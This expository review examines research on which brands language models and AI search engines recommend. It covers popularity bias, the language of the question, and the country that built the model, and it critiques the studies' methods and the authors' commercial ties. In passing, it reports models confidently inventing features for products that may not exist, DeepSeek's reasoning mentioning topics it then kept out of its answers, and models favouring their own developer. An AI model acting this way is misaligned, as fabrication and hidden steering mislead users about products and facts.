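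The preference often reversed when the user mentioned a country. Kamruzzaman and colleagues told the models they were from a given country and asked whether to buy a global or a local brand at the same price. GPT-4o chose local in 75% of cases, and two of the other three models did so even more often. The fourth, Google's Gemma, chose local in only 23%. GPT-4o's choice also depended on the product. It always chose local for drinks but chose global for electronics in 98% of cases. A model could answer "local" without knowing any local brands, so the test measures a general preference and not whether the model would name a brand like Fiken.

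Chen and Chen asked ChatGPT and Perplexity fifty questions about colas and other sodas. They sorted the 986 brand mentions in the answers using a list of major brands, such as Coca-Cola and Pepsi, and a list of small or regional brands. Major brands received 62.2% of the mentions, small or regional brands 9.0%, and brands on neither list the rest. Major brands made up a larger share of the mentions in Perplexity's answers (67.9%) than in ChatGPT's (56.3%).

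The questions largely determined this result. Many were requests for the most popular cola, the best-selling soda in the world or the classic brands everyone knows, and Coca-Cola is a correct answer to all of those. Chen and Chen also did not compare the mentions with sales. If the major brands account for more than 62.2% of soda sales, they were underrepresented in the answers. The test shows that chatbots name famous brands when asked for them, which is not evidence of bias.

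### When products are equal and when they differ

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three commercial models a list of ten skincare products, one of them from a real brand such as CeraVe. They controlled for quality by inventing the other nine brands and giving all ten products the same ingredients, price, rating and number of reviews. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials, whereas a model with no brand preference would have recommended it about 10% of the time.

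They then compared the real brand with one invented brand at a time. When the invented brand had clearly better details, the models chose the real one in only 1.7% to 4.6% of trials, depending on the product type. They estimated that the models would choose the invented brand half the time if its rating was 0.075 stars higher or its price was 7.3% lower. Claude Sonnet was much less likely than the others to choose the invented brand. With the smallest improvement in rating tested, it did so in 22% of trials, compared with 92% for GPT-4o mini and 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. A smaller version of the experiment with USB cables and batteries gave similar results.

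Across a further set of trials, the product details explained 82.4% of the variation in rank and the brand explained 1.2%. Those shares depend on how widely the researchers varied the ratings and prices, so they would differ in a market where products are nearly alike. Even an invented clinical claim in the description was enough for an otherwise identical product to beat the real brand in 73% of trials.

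The brand thus worked as a tiebreaker, but only among products that the experiment had named. Someone who asks for accounting software usually gives the model no list, so the model has to name an unfamiliar product before the product's rating or price can matter. Chu and Hou showed that a model will choose an unfamiliar brand from a list, but not that it would name one without a list.

A small trial added a retrieval step that gave the models only the five products whose descriptions best matched the question. The real brand was never among the five, so the models never recommended it. The simple retriever evidently did not account for how well known a brand was. Commercial search engines use many more signals, including some that reflect how well known a site is.

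### Drugs with the same active ingredient

The largest experiment on brand names concerns medicines. Researchers at Osaka Metropolitan University and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas analysed about 880,000 recommendations from five models and published the results in *Nature Health* in October 2026. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, according to *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), an announcement by the Japan Science and Technology Agency, which supported the work.

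*When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes how the researchers wrote more than 177,000 descriptions of fictional patients, each with a disease and an active ingredient, and asked the models which product to use. They varied the patients' demographic and economic circumstances. On average, a single product received 97.5% of the first choices, although U.S. regulators had approved an average of 5.5 products with the same ingredient. An even split would have given each product about 18%.

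The favoured products were mostly brand-name drugs that were prominent in Google searches and had their own Wikipedia pages. Because the competing products had the same active ingredient, differences in medical merit can explain little of the preference. The choices also often differed from what doctors prescribe. Both points make this much better evidence of popularity bias than the cola test.

In a simulation, replacing the actual mix of prescriptions with the models' choices added $55.6 million a year to the cost of the drugs, about eleven times the original total. Telling the models to put cheaper or generic products first shifted the recommendations somewhat, but they stayed concentrated on a few products.

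Part of the result may come from how people name drugs. A generic often goes by the name of its active ingredient, which the question already contained, so a model asked for a product may give a brand name because it sounds like a more complete answer. That would still direct patients to the more expensive product, but the form of the question would be a cause as well as the brand's fame.

### Which of the language results popularity bias can explain

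FreshBooks appears in the answers when a person in Oslo asks about accounting software in English, but not when the same person asks in Norwegian. Popularity bias cannot explain this difference, because FreshBooks is equally famous whichever language the question is in, and a model that preferred famous products would name it both times. Popularity bias can explain why the English answers mostly name global products, and why ClickUp and Asana appear everywhere.

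The explanation works better if popularity depends on the language of the text. Fiken is obscure in English but may be one of the most discussed accounting products in Norwegian. A model that names whatever is prominent in texts in the user's language would produce both lists from Oslo. It would also produce the planning tools if Norwegians mostly write about Asana. On this view, language and popularity act together, because the user's language determines which products the model treats as well known.

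Chu and Hou found some support for this when they chose their real brands. They asked the models for their top five brands of each kind of skincare product, without supplying any names. In English, every brand they had chosen appeared in all the lists. In Chinese, the sunscreen brand EltaMD appeared in 0% to 20% of the lists, depending on the model, and CeraVe in 33% to 100%. But language made no difference when the same models had to choose between the real brands and the invented ones. They picked the real brands every time.

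The Turkish answers from Berlin do not fit even this version. Paraşüt should be more prominent than Lexware in Turkish text, but ChatGPT named Lexware, so some information about the user's country must have outweighed that prominence.

Another possible cause is a preference for companies from one country. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT and Gemini models markedly preferred American names across ten topics and many types of user. Asked which airlines are best known for punctuality, for example, GPT-4o listed three American airlines before two Japanese ones. Such a preference fits the accounting lists less well, because FreshBooks and Wave are Canadian and Xero is from New Zealand, but these products all have a large market in English-speaking countries.

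English-language tests by Malthouse and colleagues and Parikh showed that popularity is also a poor guide to the order of names within one language. For example, models switched from Delta to Singapore Airlines, and from Google to the smaller search engine DuckDuckGo, when they were asked to pick a brand rather than just name one. These alternatives are still well known, so a brand may need some fame to be named at all, and other associations may then determine the order.

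Nobody has yet compared the local lists with local markets. A researcher could compare how often the Norwegian answers name Fiken, Tripletex, Conta and their smaller competitors with how many customers each has in Norway. If the three largest companies get nearly all the mentions, a small Norwegian supplier is as hard to find in Norwegian as Fiken is in English, and asking in the local language helps only the companies that already lead the local market.

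## Surveys of many brands across many languages

In his August experiment, Żatuchin found that language had a large effect for accounting software and none for project management software. Surveys that cover more brands and products can show which result is more typical, although researchers usually have less control over the user's location and the wording of the questions.

### Sixty-six brands in twelve languages

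In April and May 2026, Żatuchin put questions about 66 brands to three models with web search, from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The brands came from Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, the three Baltic states and four Nordic countries. He asked in twelve languages, English and the main languages of those eleven countries, and published the study in June. The 35,640 answers work out to 15 questions per brand, each asked once per model in each language.

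He then compared each brand's recommendation share in its home language with its share in English. Local brands were almost absent in English but appeared in nearly every answer in their home language, a rise of 80 percentage points. Global brands rose by only 15 points. The 65-point difference between the two groups is almost nine times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

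The language of the question changed the descriptions of the brands much less than it changed the recommendations. Answers in different languages averaged 0.825 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where the maximum is 1. Answers were slightly more similar between related languages such as Czech and Polish (0.844) than between unrelated ones (0.820). Automated scores for tone varied somewhat, with answers in Estonian, Finnish, Latvian and Lithuanian rated the most positive and those in English and the other Germanic languages the most critical. But switching from English to the home language didn't shift the tone nearly as much as it increased recommendations.

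The finding about tone is the weaker of the two. Żatuchin acknowledged in June that the scoring program could rate a clearly positive answer as negative if it was long and structured. In November, *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) corrected his analysis of a related set of answers about 20 brands. A similar program had scored nearly all of those answers as exactly zero, so the scores could barely change even if the tone changed a good deal.

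### What the 0.80 depends on

The June study could not separate language from location, as Żatuchin points out in his August paper, because the answers came through APIs without a user location. Few people outside Latvia speak Latvian, so a question in Latvian almost identifies the country by itself, while a question in English could come from anywhere. Part of the 0.80 may therefore measure how well a language indicates which country the user means.

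The wording of the supplier questions matters for the same reason. Someone who asks in English for leading postal companies, without naming a country, should not expect to hear about Lithuania's post office, but someone who asks for the leading postal companies in Lithuania should hear about it in any language. The same model would therefore show a large gap between languages with the first wording and a small one with the second.

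The related 20-brand set also had 15 questions in five groups. Some questions named the brand and asked the model to describe it, list its strengths and weaknesses, or say whether it recommends the brand. Another group asked about an industry without naming any company, and only these questions can show whether a model mentions a brand unprompted. If the June survey divided its questions in the same way, about three of its 15 were of this kind, and each brand's share in a language is based on about nine answers. That is too few to say much about any single brand, though averages over many brands are steadier.

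Translated names could also inflate the gap. Lithuania's post office is Lietuvos paštas in Lithuanian but may appear in an English answer as Lithuania Post. A program that searches only for the Lithuanian name would count the company as missing from English answers that recommend it. A program could also miss names in Lithuanian, Estonian or Finnish answers because their endings change, which would make the gap look smaller.

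Missed translations are unlikely to explain the whole result. They mostly affect companies with descriptive names, such as post offices and railways, since an invented name usually stays the same in English. Correcting this error would lower the average for local brands from 0.80 to 0.15 only if the error caused the entire gap for about four in five of them. A recount that included the translated names would show how much of the gap is real. The June paper lists the raw answers among Żatuchin's public files, but in November Żatuchin described the same deposit as aggregate data and offered the individual answers about the 20 brands only on request.

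Żatuchin sorted the brands into local and global by hand. He argues, probably rightly, that a few mistakes would not overturn so large a contrast. A more serious problem is that the two groups differ almost by definition. Few people abroad know a local brand, so a model that learned from English text should seldom name it. A global brand that already appears in 85% of English answers can gain at most 15 percentage points in another language, however strongly the model responds to language.

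The local brands were also what Żatuchin calls "local champions", companies that lead their home market. A small firm such as the invented Arvela might be missing from the answers in both languages and so show no gap. The 0.80 therefore reflects how much asking in English hides leading national companies, and is weak evidence about their smaller competitors.

None of the 66 brands has English as its home language, so the comparison cannot show whether English is a special case. An Estonian bank may be missing from answers in Danish as often as from answers in English. Żatuchin asked about every brand in all twelve languages, so he could check this with his existing data. If the bank is missing from answers in every foreign language, the cause is probably those languages' lack of a link to Estonia rather than the dominance of English.

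Żatuchin has since revised his paper on the web pages cited in the same survey. In the new version, he writes that the surviving records do not show which versions of the models he used and do not fully record the settings. That makes the survey hard to repeat exactly. He did not recalculate the 0.80 and the 0.15 in either of his November revisions.

The June paper states that Rankfor.AI had no influence on the research, which is difficult to reconcile with Żatuchin being the company's chief executive. The paper also cites one of the company's commercial products, an index of brand visibility, as evidence. Its conclusion that companies should monitor AI answers in several languages would bring Rankfor.AI business. These conflicts of interest don't make the counts wrong, but a group with no commercial interest in the result needs to confirm the size of the effect.

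### Ten product categories in six languages

Chen, Chen and colleagues at the University of Toronto wrote ten English questions for each of ten product categories: smartphones, laptops, headphones, smartwatches, electric vehicles, games consoles, home appliances, fitness equipment, camera gear and outdoor gear. Most asked for a ranking, such as the ten best brands. An OpenAI model translated the questions into Chinese, Japanese, German, French and Spanish. In August 2025 the researchers put all the versions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity with web search on. They measured how much the brands and cited sites in the answers to each translated version overlapped with those in the answers to the English version.

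The cited sites mostly changed with the language. ChatGPT's English answers had almost no sites in common with its answers in any other language. Perplexity's overlap was also low in most categories, reaching about 0.22 for laptops in German. Gemini's overlap was highest in German too, at about 0.32. Only Claude often cited the same sites across languages. The overlap in ordinary Google results was mostly between 0 and 0.1.

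The brands changed much less. In several categories, including smartphones, cameras and outdoor gear, the overlap between the brands Claude named in English and in another language was near or above 0.5. An overlap of 0.5 means that two equally long lists share two-thirds of their names. For ChatGPT and Perplexity, the overlap was medium to high for laptops and cameras. ChatGPT could therefore cite entirely different sites in German and English and still recommend many of the same laptops.

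Part of this contrast arises because there are far fewer well-known laptop brands than websites that review laptops. If only 12 brands are well known enough to make a list, any two lists of ten must share at least eight names, an overlap of at least 8/12, or 0.67, even if the model picks at random. Thousands of websites review laptops, so two sets of ten sites can easily have nothing in common. A high overlap in brands means that a buyer sees similar names in both languages, but the model may still reason differently in each.

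### Translation compared with rewording

Translating a question also rewords it, so Chen and colleagues tested rewording separately. They gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity seven variants of each English question. Some asked for a reason, a source, a quotation or a confidence score with each item. Others explicitly asked for a ranking, turned the question into a command, or reduced it to keywords.

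These changes affected the lists less than translation did. In many categories, the overlap with the original list of brands was above 0.6 for ChatGPT and between 0.4 and 0.7 for Gemini. Perplexity's lists varied most, with low overlap for games consoles. The sites the chatbots cited changed more than the brands, but far less than under translation.

However, the variants were mild, and most changed the format of the answer but not the product description. Jack and colleagues found an overlap of only 0.29 for rewording, well below most of the Toronto values, and an even lower overlap for changes of region or language. Both studies found that translation changed the lists more than rewording did, but their results differ widely on how much rewording matters.

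Chen and colleagues also did not measure how much the lists change when someone repeats the same question. If asking the same English question twice produced lists with an overlap of 0.6, an overlap of 0.5 between English and French would be nearly as high as could be expected. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how much of the difference in a category comes from the language.

### Engines that cite local sites and engines that prefer English

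The four engines also differed in the language of their sources. When Chen and colleagues asked questions in languages other than English, ChatGPT and Perplexity mostly cited sites in the language of the question, while Claude overwhelmingly cited English ones. Gemini fell in between. Questions in Japanese and French produced the largest shares of local-language sites, while those in German and Spanish often produced a larger share of English sites.

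These shares probably overstate the role of English, because the researchers labeled each site, not each page, by its main language. A German page on a mostly English site would count as English. They used the same OpenAI model for the labeling that they tested as ChatGPT. The engines can still be compared, because the same rule applied to all of them.

Claude preferred English sources, while ChatGPT switched to local sites, but in many categories both named largely the same brands across languages. For products like cameras, the language of the sources therefore seems to have had little effect on which brands the chatbots named.

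All these models are now old, and Chen and colleagues warn that the figures describe only August 2025. A count by Temso, another vendor in this field, suggests that engines still differed in early 2026. It covers more than 7 million citations in twelve countries and six languages other than English. Google's AI Overviews cited sources in the user's language 85% of the time, 34 percentage points more than the lowest of the four systems. When people asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, in Dutch, 54% of its sources were in English and 38% in Dutch.

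The Toronto paper has commercial ties, though it comes from a university. Chen and colleagues thank ktau.ai, a company that helps brands appear in AI answers, for its support, and they end by arguing that brands need an "essential managed service" of this kind. Their measurements don't depend on that advice, and a finding that brand lists are fairly stable across languages gives companies less reason to pay for help in each language.

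### Coffee in four countries

A smaller survey, Goyal's *Ask AI in the local language, get different brands* (2026), has the baseline that the Toronto experiment lacks. Goyal used ten questions about coffee, such as which beans suit a bean-to-cup machine and where to buy freshly roasted coffee online. She asked each question twice in English and twice in the local language from Germany, France, Japan and Brazil. All of the roughly 650 answers date from 4 October 2026.

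The table gives the median overlap between the brands in the two languages, followed by the median overlap between two runs in one language.

| Engine | Germany | France | Japan | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 11% / 74% | 4% / 64% | 6% / 78% | 6% / 55% |
| Google AI Mode | 7% / 37% | 11% / 32% | 0% / 20% | – |
| Gemini | 9% / 38% | 8% / 33% | 3% / 24% | – |
| Microsoft Copilot | 7% / 38% | 9% / 27% | 8% / 25% | 18% / 48% |
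| ChatGPT | 21% / 28% | – | – | – |

In every case, changing the language altered the list more than repeating the question did. The difference was clearest for Perplexity, which gave nearly the same list when asked twice in one language and an almost entirely different list in the other. Across all engines and countries, changing the language had the larger effect for 132 of the 145 questions Goyal could compare. The pattern is consistent, although the 145 questions are not independent tests because the same ten subjects recur.

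The result for ChatGPT is much less certain. Its German and English lists overlapped by 21%, compared with 28% for repeats of the same question in the same language, so most of the difference could be ordinary variation between answers. For eight of the ten questions, lists differed more between languages than between repeats. If language had no effect, that would still happen for eight or more questions about 5% of the time. A researcher who compared only one German and one English answer might have attributed the whole difference to language.

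Goyal's baseline measures how much answers vary when the same question is repeated, but not when it is reworded. She had the questions written naturally in each language, with an English version of each, so the two versions may differ in more than language. Most of the coffee figures are far below the 0.29 that Jack and colleagues found for rewording, which suggests that changing the language has an effect beyond that of rewording, although the two studies covered different products and engines.

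Spelling differences are also unlikely to be the main cause. Goyal matched Japanese and Latin spellings for many well-known brands, but the count may miss some smaller ones, which would make the Japanese lists look more different than they are. However, German, French and English use the same alphabet, and the overlaps in Germany and France were nearly as low.

Perplexity received no user location in this set-up, while the other engines received their questions from within each country. If location could make up for the language of the question, the other engines' English and local-language lists should have overlapped more than Perplexity's. In Germany and France, the overlap for most of those engines was about as small as Perplexity's. The comparison is rough because the engines differ in many other ways, but it agrees with the English answers in Tallinn and Istanbul, which named no local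 accounting software despite the user's location.

On most engines, answers in the local language also cited more sites with the country's own web domain. Google AI Mode in Japan was the clear exception. This pattern would fit if searches in German find German shops and reviews, but it doesn't show that those pages changed which brands were named.

Goyal is the founder of Stellarcast, which measures how visible brands are in AI answers, and her article invites readers to order an audit in their customers' language. So, like Żatuchin, she has an incentive to find large differences. Using repeats makes her study more convincing than most vendors' surveys, but it covers only one product on one day.

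### Why some categories change more than others

The surveys seem to disagree. Local brands went from almost none of the answers to nearly all of them in Żatuchin's survey, and coffee lists changed almost completely, while lists of laptops and cameras stayed fairly similar. Some of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things. Suppose an English answer names five global banks, and the Estonian answer replaces one of them with an Estonian bank. The two answers share four of the six banks named, an overlap of 0.67, which looks stable even though the Estonian bank's recommendation share has risen from 0 to 100%.

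Differences between markets probably explain most of the rest. The same few companies sell cameras and laptops almost everywhere, and reviewers in every language write about the same products. Coffee roasters and post offices mostly serve one country, so texts in each language discuss different companies. The Toronto study's results fit this explanation. Chen and colleagues found more overlap for cameras and laptops than for home appliances and fitness equipment, where buyers in different countries are more likely to choose local or regional brands.

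A much larger vendor survey, Profound (2026), found a similar pattern, though it compared countries rather than languages. It covered over 1.9 billion user conversations in more than 50 industries. In 24 of the 30 industries with data from several regions, at least one European country had a leading brand that was not among the top five in the United States. Local patterns were clearest in airlines, banking, groceries, insurance, gyms and property. Only seven brands led across most markets. Of these, only Toyota and McDonald's ranked first in every market with data; the others were Shell, IKEA, Marriott, Skyscanner and Amazon.

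A local service can still have a worldwide leader. McDonald's customers eat at a restaurant near them, but the same company runs or franchises restaurants in most countries. The gap therefore depends on whether the same companies lead in different countries, not on whether customers buy nearby. Regulation can cause different companies to lead in different countries, as it may in banking and accounting software, but so can shipping costs, taste or history.

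The sources chatbots cite follow a similar pattern. Profound found that in countries where a regional brand led, 46% to 59% of citations went to sites using the country's own domain. The share was 12 to 17 points lower where no local brand led. Temso found that 77% of citations about school education were in the user's language, 41 points more than in the least localised industry. Schools teach national curricula, so an English page about American schools is of little use to a parent in Poland.

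Local sources may not be the reason local brands rank first, since a company that leads its market attracts local coverage. Another of Profound's findings is evidence against a close link between the sources a chatbot cites and the brands it recommends. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in June 2026, the number of different sites it cited fell in 56 of 58 industries, yet in the median industry, nine of the ten leading brands kept their position. A chatbot can evidently replace many of its sources without changing its leading recommendations, as ChatGPT also did when the Toronto researchers asked about laptops in different languages.

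A category with local suppliers can also show no gap, as project management software did in Żatuchin's August experiment. An overlap close to 1 may therefore mean that a category has no local companies, or that it has some and the chatbot leaves them out in every language. Only comparing the chatbot's answers with an independent list of each country's suppliers can show which is true.

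## Models built in different countries answering the same questions

Most of the surveys change the language of a question and compare one chatbot's answers. The reverse experiment keeps the question in one language and changes the model. If an American and a Chinese model name different companies in response to the same English question, the query language cannot explain the difference.

An American and a Chinese model may name different companies, people or products because their developers trained them on different mixes of text, tuned them differently afterwards, connected only one of them to web search, or taught one to write longer answers with more names. Comparing models by country doesn't separate these causes, so a difference between the two is only preliminary evidence about the effect of training data.

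### Thirty software brands and six models

Huang, Situ and Ye (2025), in *Cultural Encoding in Large Language Models*, applied this design to 30 brands of collaboration and office software. They questioned three American models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.2 and ByteDance's Doubao). From 2,800 question-model pairs, they removed 891 whose questions contained Chinese characters. For the remaining 1,909, they recorded whether the answer mentioned the brand under study.

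| Origin of the brand | American models | Chinese models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 72.1% | 81.3% | 9.2 points |
| Chinese | 31.2% | 96.8% | 65.6 points |
| Global or mixed | 71.6% | 88.6% | 17.0 points |
| All brands | 58.3% | 88.9% | 30.6 points |

They conclude that the origin of the training data, not language, causes the difference. But all the questions they analysed were in English, so the experiment cannot show that language matters less than training data. They use the term "Existence Gap" for a brand's absence from a model's training data, which keeps the brand out of the model's answers however good the product is.

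Seven of the ten question types contain the brand's name, such as "What is [Brand]?" and "What is the pricing for [Brand]?", so many of the mentions may only repeat the name from the question. A model scores one for repeating the name and guessing, and zero for replying "I'm not familiar with that platform".

Questions that ask for recommendations should be better evidence. On these, the American models mentioned the brand in 51.3% of answers and the Chinese models in 90.4%. The Chinese figure is hard to believe. Huang and colleagues wrote questions of every type for every brand, and their example of this type is "Recommend collaboration tools". To include the brand under study 90% of the time, answers to such general questions would have to name about 27 of the 30 brands on average, while the typical list in Parikh's experiment named four. Either the actual questions hinted at the brand,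 or the figure measures something other than how often answers mentioned it.

The Chinese models also mentioned Western brands more often than the American models did, which training data alone would not predict. Longer answers, or a habit of repeating brand names from the question, would raise the mention rate for every brand. If such a habit adds 9.2 points, as it may for Western brands, subtracting it from the 65.6-point gap for Chinese brands still leaves a large gap of 56.4 points. However, most of the questions behind that gap named the brand.

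### Other explanations for the gap

The published p-value, below 0.001, treats the 1,909 answers as independent evidence, but the comparison between countries rests on only three models from each. Six models can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if every Chinese model scored above every American one, that order would occur by chance one time in 20. Huang and colleagues don't report rates for individual models, so readers cannot tell whether every Chinese model did score higher.

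Models from one company can differ as much as models from two countries. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) compared the investment advice that different models gave. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus put 65% of the money into mutual funds, while OpenAI's GPT-4o favoured savings and its older GPT-3.5 Turbo put the largest share into stocks. Someone comparing Qwen-Plus with only one of the OpenAI models could easily have mistaken the difference for one between China and the United States.

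Web search is another possible cause. The GPT-4o version in the software test could search the web, and Huang and colleagues describe Gemini as having access to current information. Chatbots from the same country can also read different pages. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Law of One Price*, Da, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked three Chinese chatbots about the shipping company COSCO's difficulties overseas and told them to search international financial news. Baidu's ERNIE used only mainland Chinese sites. DeepSeek used 48 sites, nine of them in English, and Moonshot AI's Kimi used 17, all in English.

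The paper's records are also unreliable. Huang and colleagues posted it on 30 December 2025 but date their data collection to November and December 2026, probably a slip for 2025. The comparison depends on all six models answering the same questions, but they cannot have done so, because neither 2,800 nor 1,909 is divisible by six.

### A product named after the authors' company

The paper's main case is Zhizibianjie, which Huang and colleagues describe as a platform for messaging, video calls and file sharing. The American models mentioned it in none of their 32 answers, and the Chinese models mentioned it in 21 of 32 (65.6%). All three authors work for a Shenzhen firm called OmniEdge (Zhizibianjie) AI Consulting, and their abstract gives "OmniEdge" as the product's other name. However, they declare no financial conflict and write that the product "does not represent a commercial relationship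 with the research team". The paper also offers companies an 18-month plan for becoming visible to AI models, which is advice an AI consultancy could sell.

The figures for this case are inconsistent. The published chi-square of 21.33 is the value for 16 mentions out of 32. With 21 mentions it would be 31.3. Either difference would be significant, but the count of zero is also doubtful, because the paper's example of a failure is the GPT-4o reply "I don't have information about Zhizibianjie", which contains the name.

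The most important question is whether the Chinese models described the product accurately. Qwen3 recommended it for its real-time translation and low price, and DeepSeek said it had a strong presence in Asian markets. Huang and colleagues present these replies as detailed knowledge, but they do not report checking the claims and give no source for the product's features. They also withhold the full answers, citing the providers' terms of service.

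A question such as "What features does Zhizibianjie offer?" implies that the product exists, and a model can easily make up plausible features for collaboration software. If the Chinese models did this, the gap measures how readily they guess, and the American models gave the better answers. Asking all six models about invented products with Chinese-sounding names would have tested this.

### Forecasts for nearly 5,000 Chinese companies

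In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1 to describe 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen and forecast their share prices and earnings. They then repeated the test with 100 invented companies. The two models' forecasts and descriptions of the invented companies did not differ significantly, so a Chinese-sounding name alone did not make either model more optimistic than the other. Both models also described these companies even though they did not exist, which illustrates why a fluent description does not prove that a model knows about a company.

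For the real companies, the American model's price forecasts were on average 2.4 yuan higher than DeepSeek's, or about 12.5% of the average share price, and its errors were 12.3% larger. The higher forecasts are the opposite of home bias, the tendency of investors to prefer companies from their own country.

Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to news that the American model lacked. Over two years, the average company appeared in about 27 articles in Chinese financial media and fewer than two in American media, and the Chinese coverage was more negative. If missing bad news explains the American model's optimism, the model should be pessimistic about companies whose good news it lacked. Consistent with this, the estimated price difference reversed to about −0.7 yuan for companies whose good news appeared almost only in Chinese media.

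The researchers also gave both models summaries of the Chinese news about each company. GPT-4.1's price forecasts dropped while DeepSeek's barely moved, so the difference between them fell from 2.4 yuan to −0.8 yuan, which is not significantly different from zero. The two models' forecasts also did not differ significantly for 5,844 American companies, which were presumably well covered in both models' training data.

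This is much better evidence for the role of information than the software test, because the researchers changed the information given to the models. It isn't proof, because news placed in a question can override a difference in tuning as well as fill a gap in knowledge, so the models might have converged either way. Cao and colleagues also argue that the complete disappearance of the gap suggests the news was missing from the training data rather than weakly learned. That doesn't follow if a model simply gives more weight to the text in a question than to what it learned in training. The reversal for companies with missing good news is harder to explain by tuning.

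The study measured optimism, not which companies a model names. The two may be inversely related, since a model trained on little text about a Chinese company may seldom mention it unprompted but describe it too favorably when asked.

### Which brands DeepSeek recommends

A comparison by Rienecker and colleagues, from the company Stupid Human and the University of Oxford, used questions closer to ordinary requests for advice. In March 2025, working from Sweden, they put 2,070 English questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 and took the top five names from each answer. They then divided the number of places that went to American names by the number that went to Asian names. Some of the results follow, as geometric means of this ratio over nine types of user. A value of 2 means two American names for each Asian one.

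| Topic | Gemini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel chains | 12.7 | 11.1 | 6.4 |
| Running shoes | 6.8 | 7.2 | 9.1 |
| Electric cars | 4.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Laptops | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Smartphones | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

DeepSeek leaned less towards American names than the other two models for hotels and electric cars, but more for running shoes. It did not significantly favour Asian names in any of the eight topics where this was compared. It put Tesla in its top five in 89% of answers about electric cars, although China's BYD sells more electric cars. The table contradicts the claim in the paper's discussion that the American models' ratios approached or exceeded 7 to 1 in every comparison.

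These results are compatible with Chinese models mentioning Chinese brands often. Huang and colleagues mostly gave the model a name, while Rienecker and colleagues let the model choose which names to mention. The three models they tested are now old. The Asian group also includes Japanese and Korean companies, so the ratios don't measure a preference for Chinese companies alone.

### Preference for a model's own country

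There is more research on home-country preference in answers to political questions. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate six world leaders from 1 to 5 on four areas of policy. DeepSeek rated China's Xi Jinping much higher than OpenAI's, xAI's and Mistral's models did, but it consistently rated France's Emmanuel Macron above Xi. Whether DeepSeek favours its own country therefore depends on whether its ratings of Xi are compared with other models' ratings of him or with its own ratings of other leaders. Mistral, which is French, did not rate Macron higher than the other models did.

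Ratings of press freedom show a similar pattern. In *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (2025), five of six models rated their home country better than their ratings of other countries would predict. The effect was largest for DeepSeek, and Mistral was again the exception.

The developer's country seems to matter little for a model's broader values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave two questionnaires on morals and values to ten Chinese and ten American models. All 20 answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and asking in Chinese changed this only slightly. A likely reason is that Chinese developers also train on a great deal of English text. For example, DeepSeek has described its training data as 2 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, according to Chang and colleagues.

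Developers can also give a model rules about what it may discuss. Chang and colleagues asked DeepSeek to rate Xi. In its written reasoning, the model routinely mentioned avoiding sensitive topics such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, although its final answers did not bring them up. Such rules are a poor guide to how chatbots answer questions about accounting software, where a government has little reason to intervene.

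AI companies may be a special case. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models associated "good" more strongly with the company that had trained them than with its rivals. When the researchers told a model that it came from another company, the preference moved to that company. The training data had not changed, so the frequency of the names in it cannot explain the shift. But the test measured word associations, and a model might still recommend a rival's product.

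### Changing the model and the language together

Varying both the model's country of origin and the query language lets researchers compare the two effects and see whether one depends on the other. Lim and Röttger (2026) did this in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, using 60 political issues from American and Chinese news. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3 36,000 prompts each, half in English and half in Chinese, asking for letters, reports and stories about these issues. Another model classified each answer as a refusal or as one of five stances, from wholly favourable to wholly critical.

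To compare two sets of answers, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the stances have identical shares and grows as they differ:

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of stance i in the two sets. The average was 0.066 when the language changed and 0.056 when the model's country of origin changed. Language mattered slightly more overall, mainly because of the issues about China, but the model's origin mattered more on most American issues.

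The averages don't show how much the two effects depend on each other. The next table gives the share of wholly or mostly favourable answers on issues about China, averaged over the two models from each country.

| | English prompts | Chinese prompts | Effect of language |
|---|---|---|---|
| American models | 11.6% | 26.7% | 15.1 points |
| Chinese models | 14.5% | 38.5% | 24.1 points |
| Effect of origin | 2.9 points | 11.9 points | |

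The American and Chinese models were almost equally favourable to China when asked in English, but 11.9 points apart when asked in Chinese. An experiment with only English questions, like the one on software brands, would have missed most of the effect of a model's country of origin on these issues. The shift in the American models is consistent with the *Nature* study on state media.

Other studies disagree about whether DeepSeek is more biased in Chinese or English. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, used 1,200 questions and found the most pro-government bias in simplified Chinese and almost none in English. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek did worse in English, passing one of ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty compared with five of ten in Chinese. The researchers suspect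 deliberate tuning aimed at foreign readers. With only ten questions per language, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.14, so the difference may be due to chance.

Cao and colleagues ran the closest equivalent test for companies when they repeated their forecasts with questions in Mandarin. The gap between the American and the Chinese model shrank from 2.4 to 1.5 yuan, whereas on political issues about China, asking in Chinese had widened the gap. Perhaps a Mandarin question helps an American model recall what it learned about a company from Chinese text, while on politics it also strengthens the effect of the Chinese developers' tuning.

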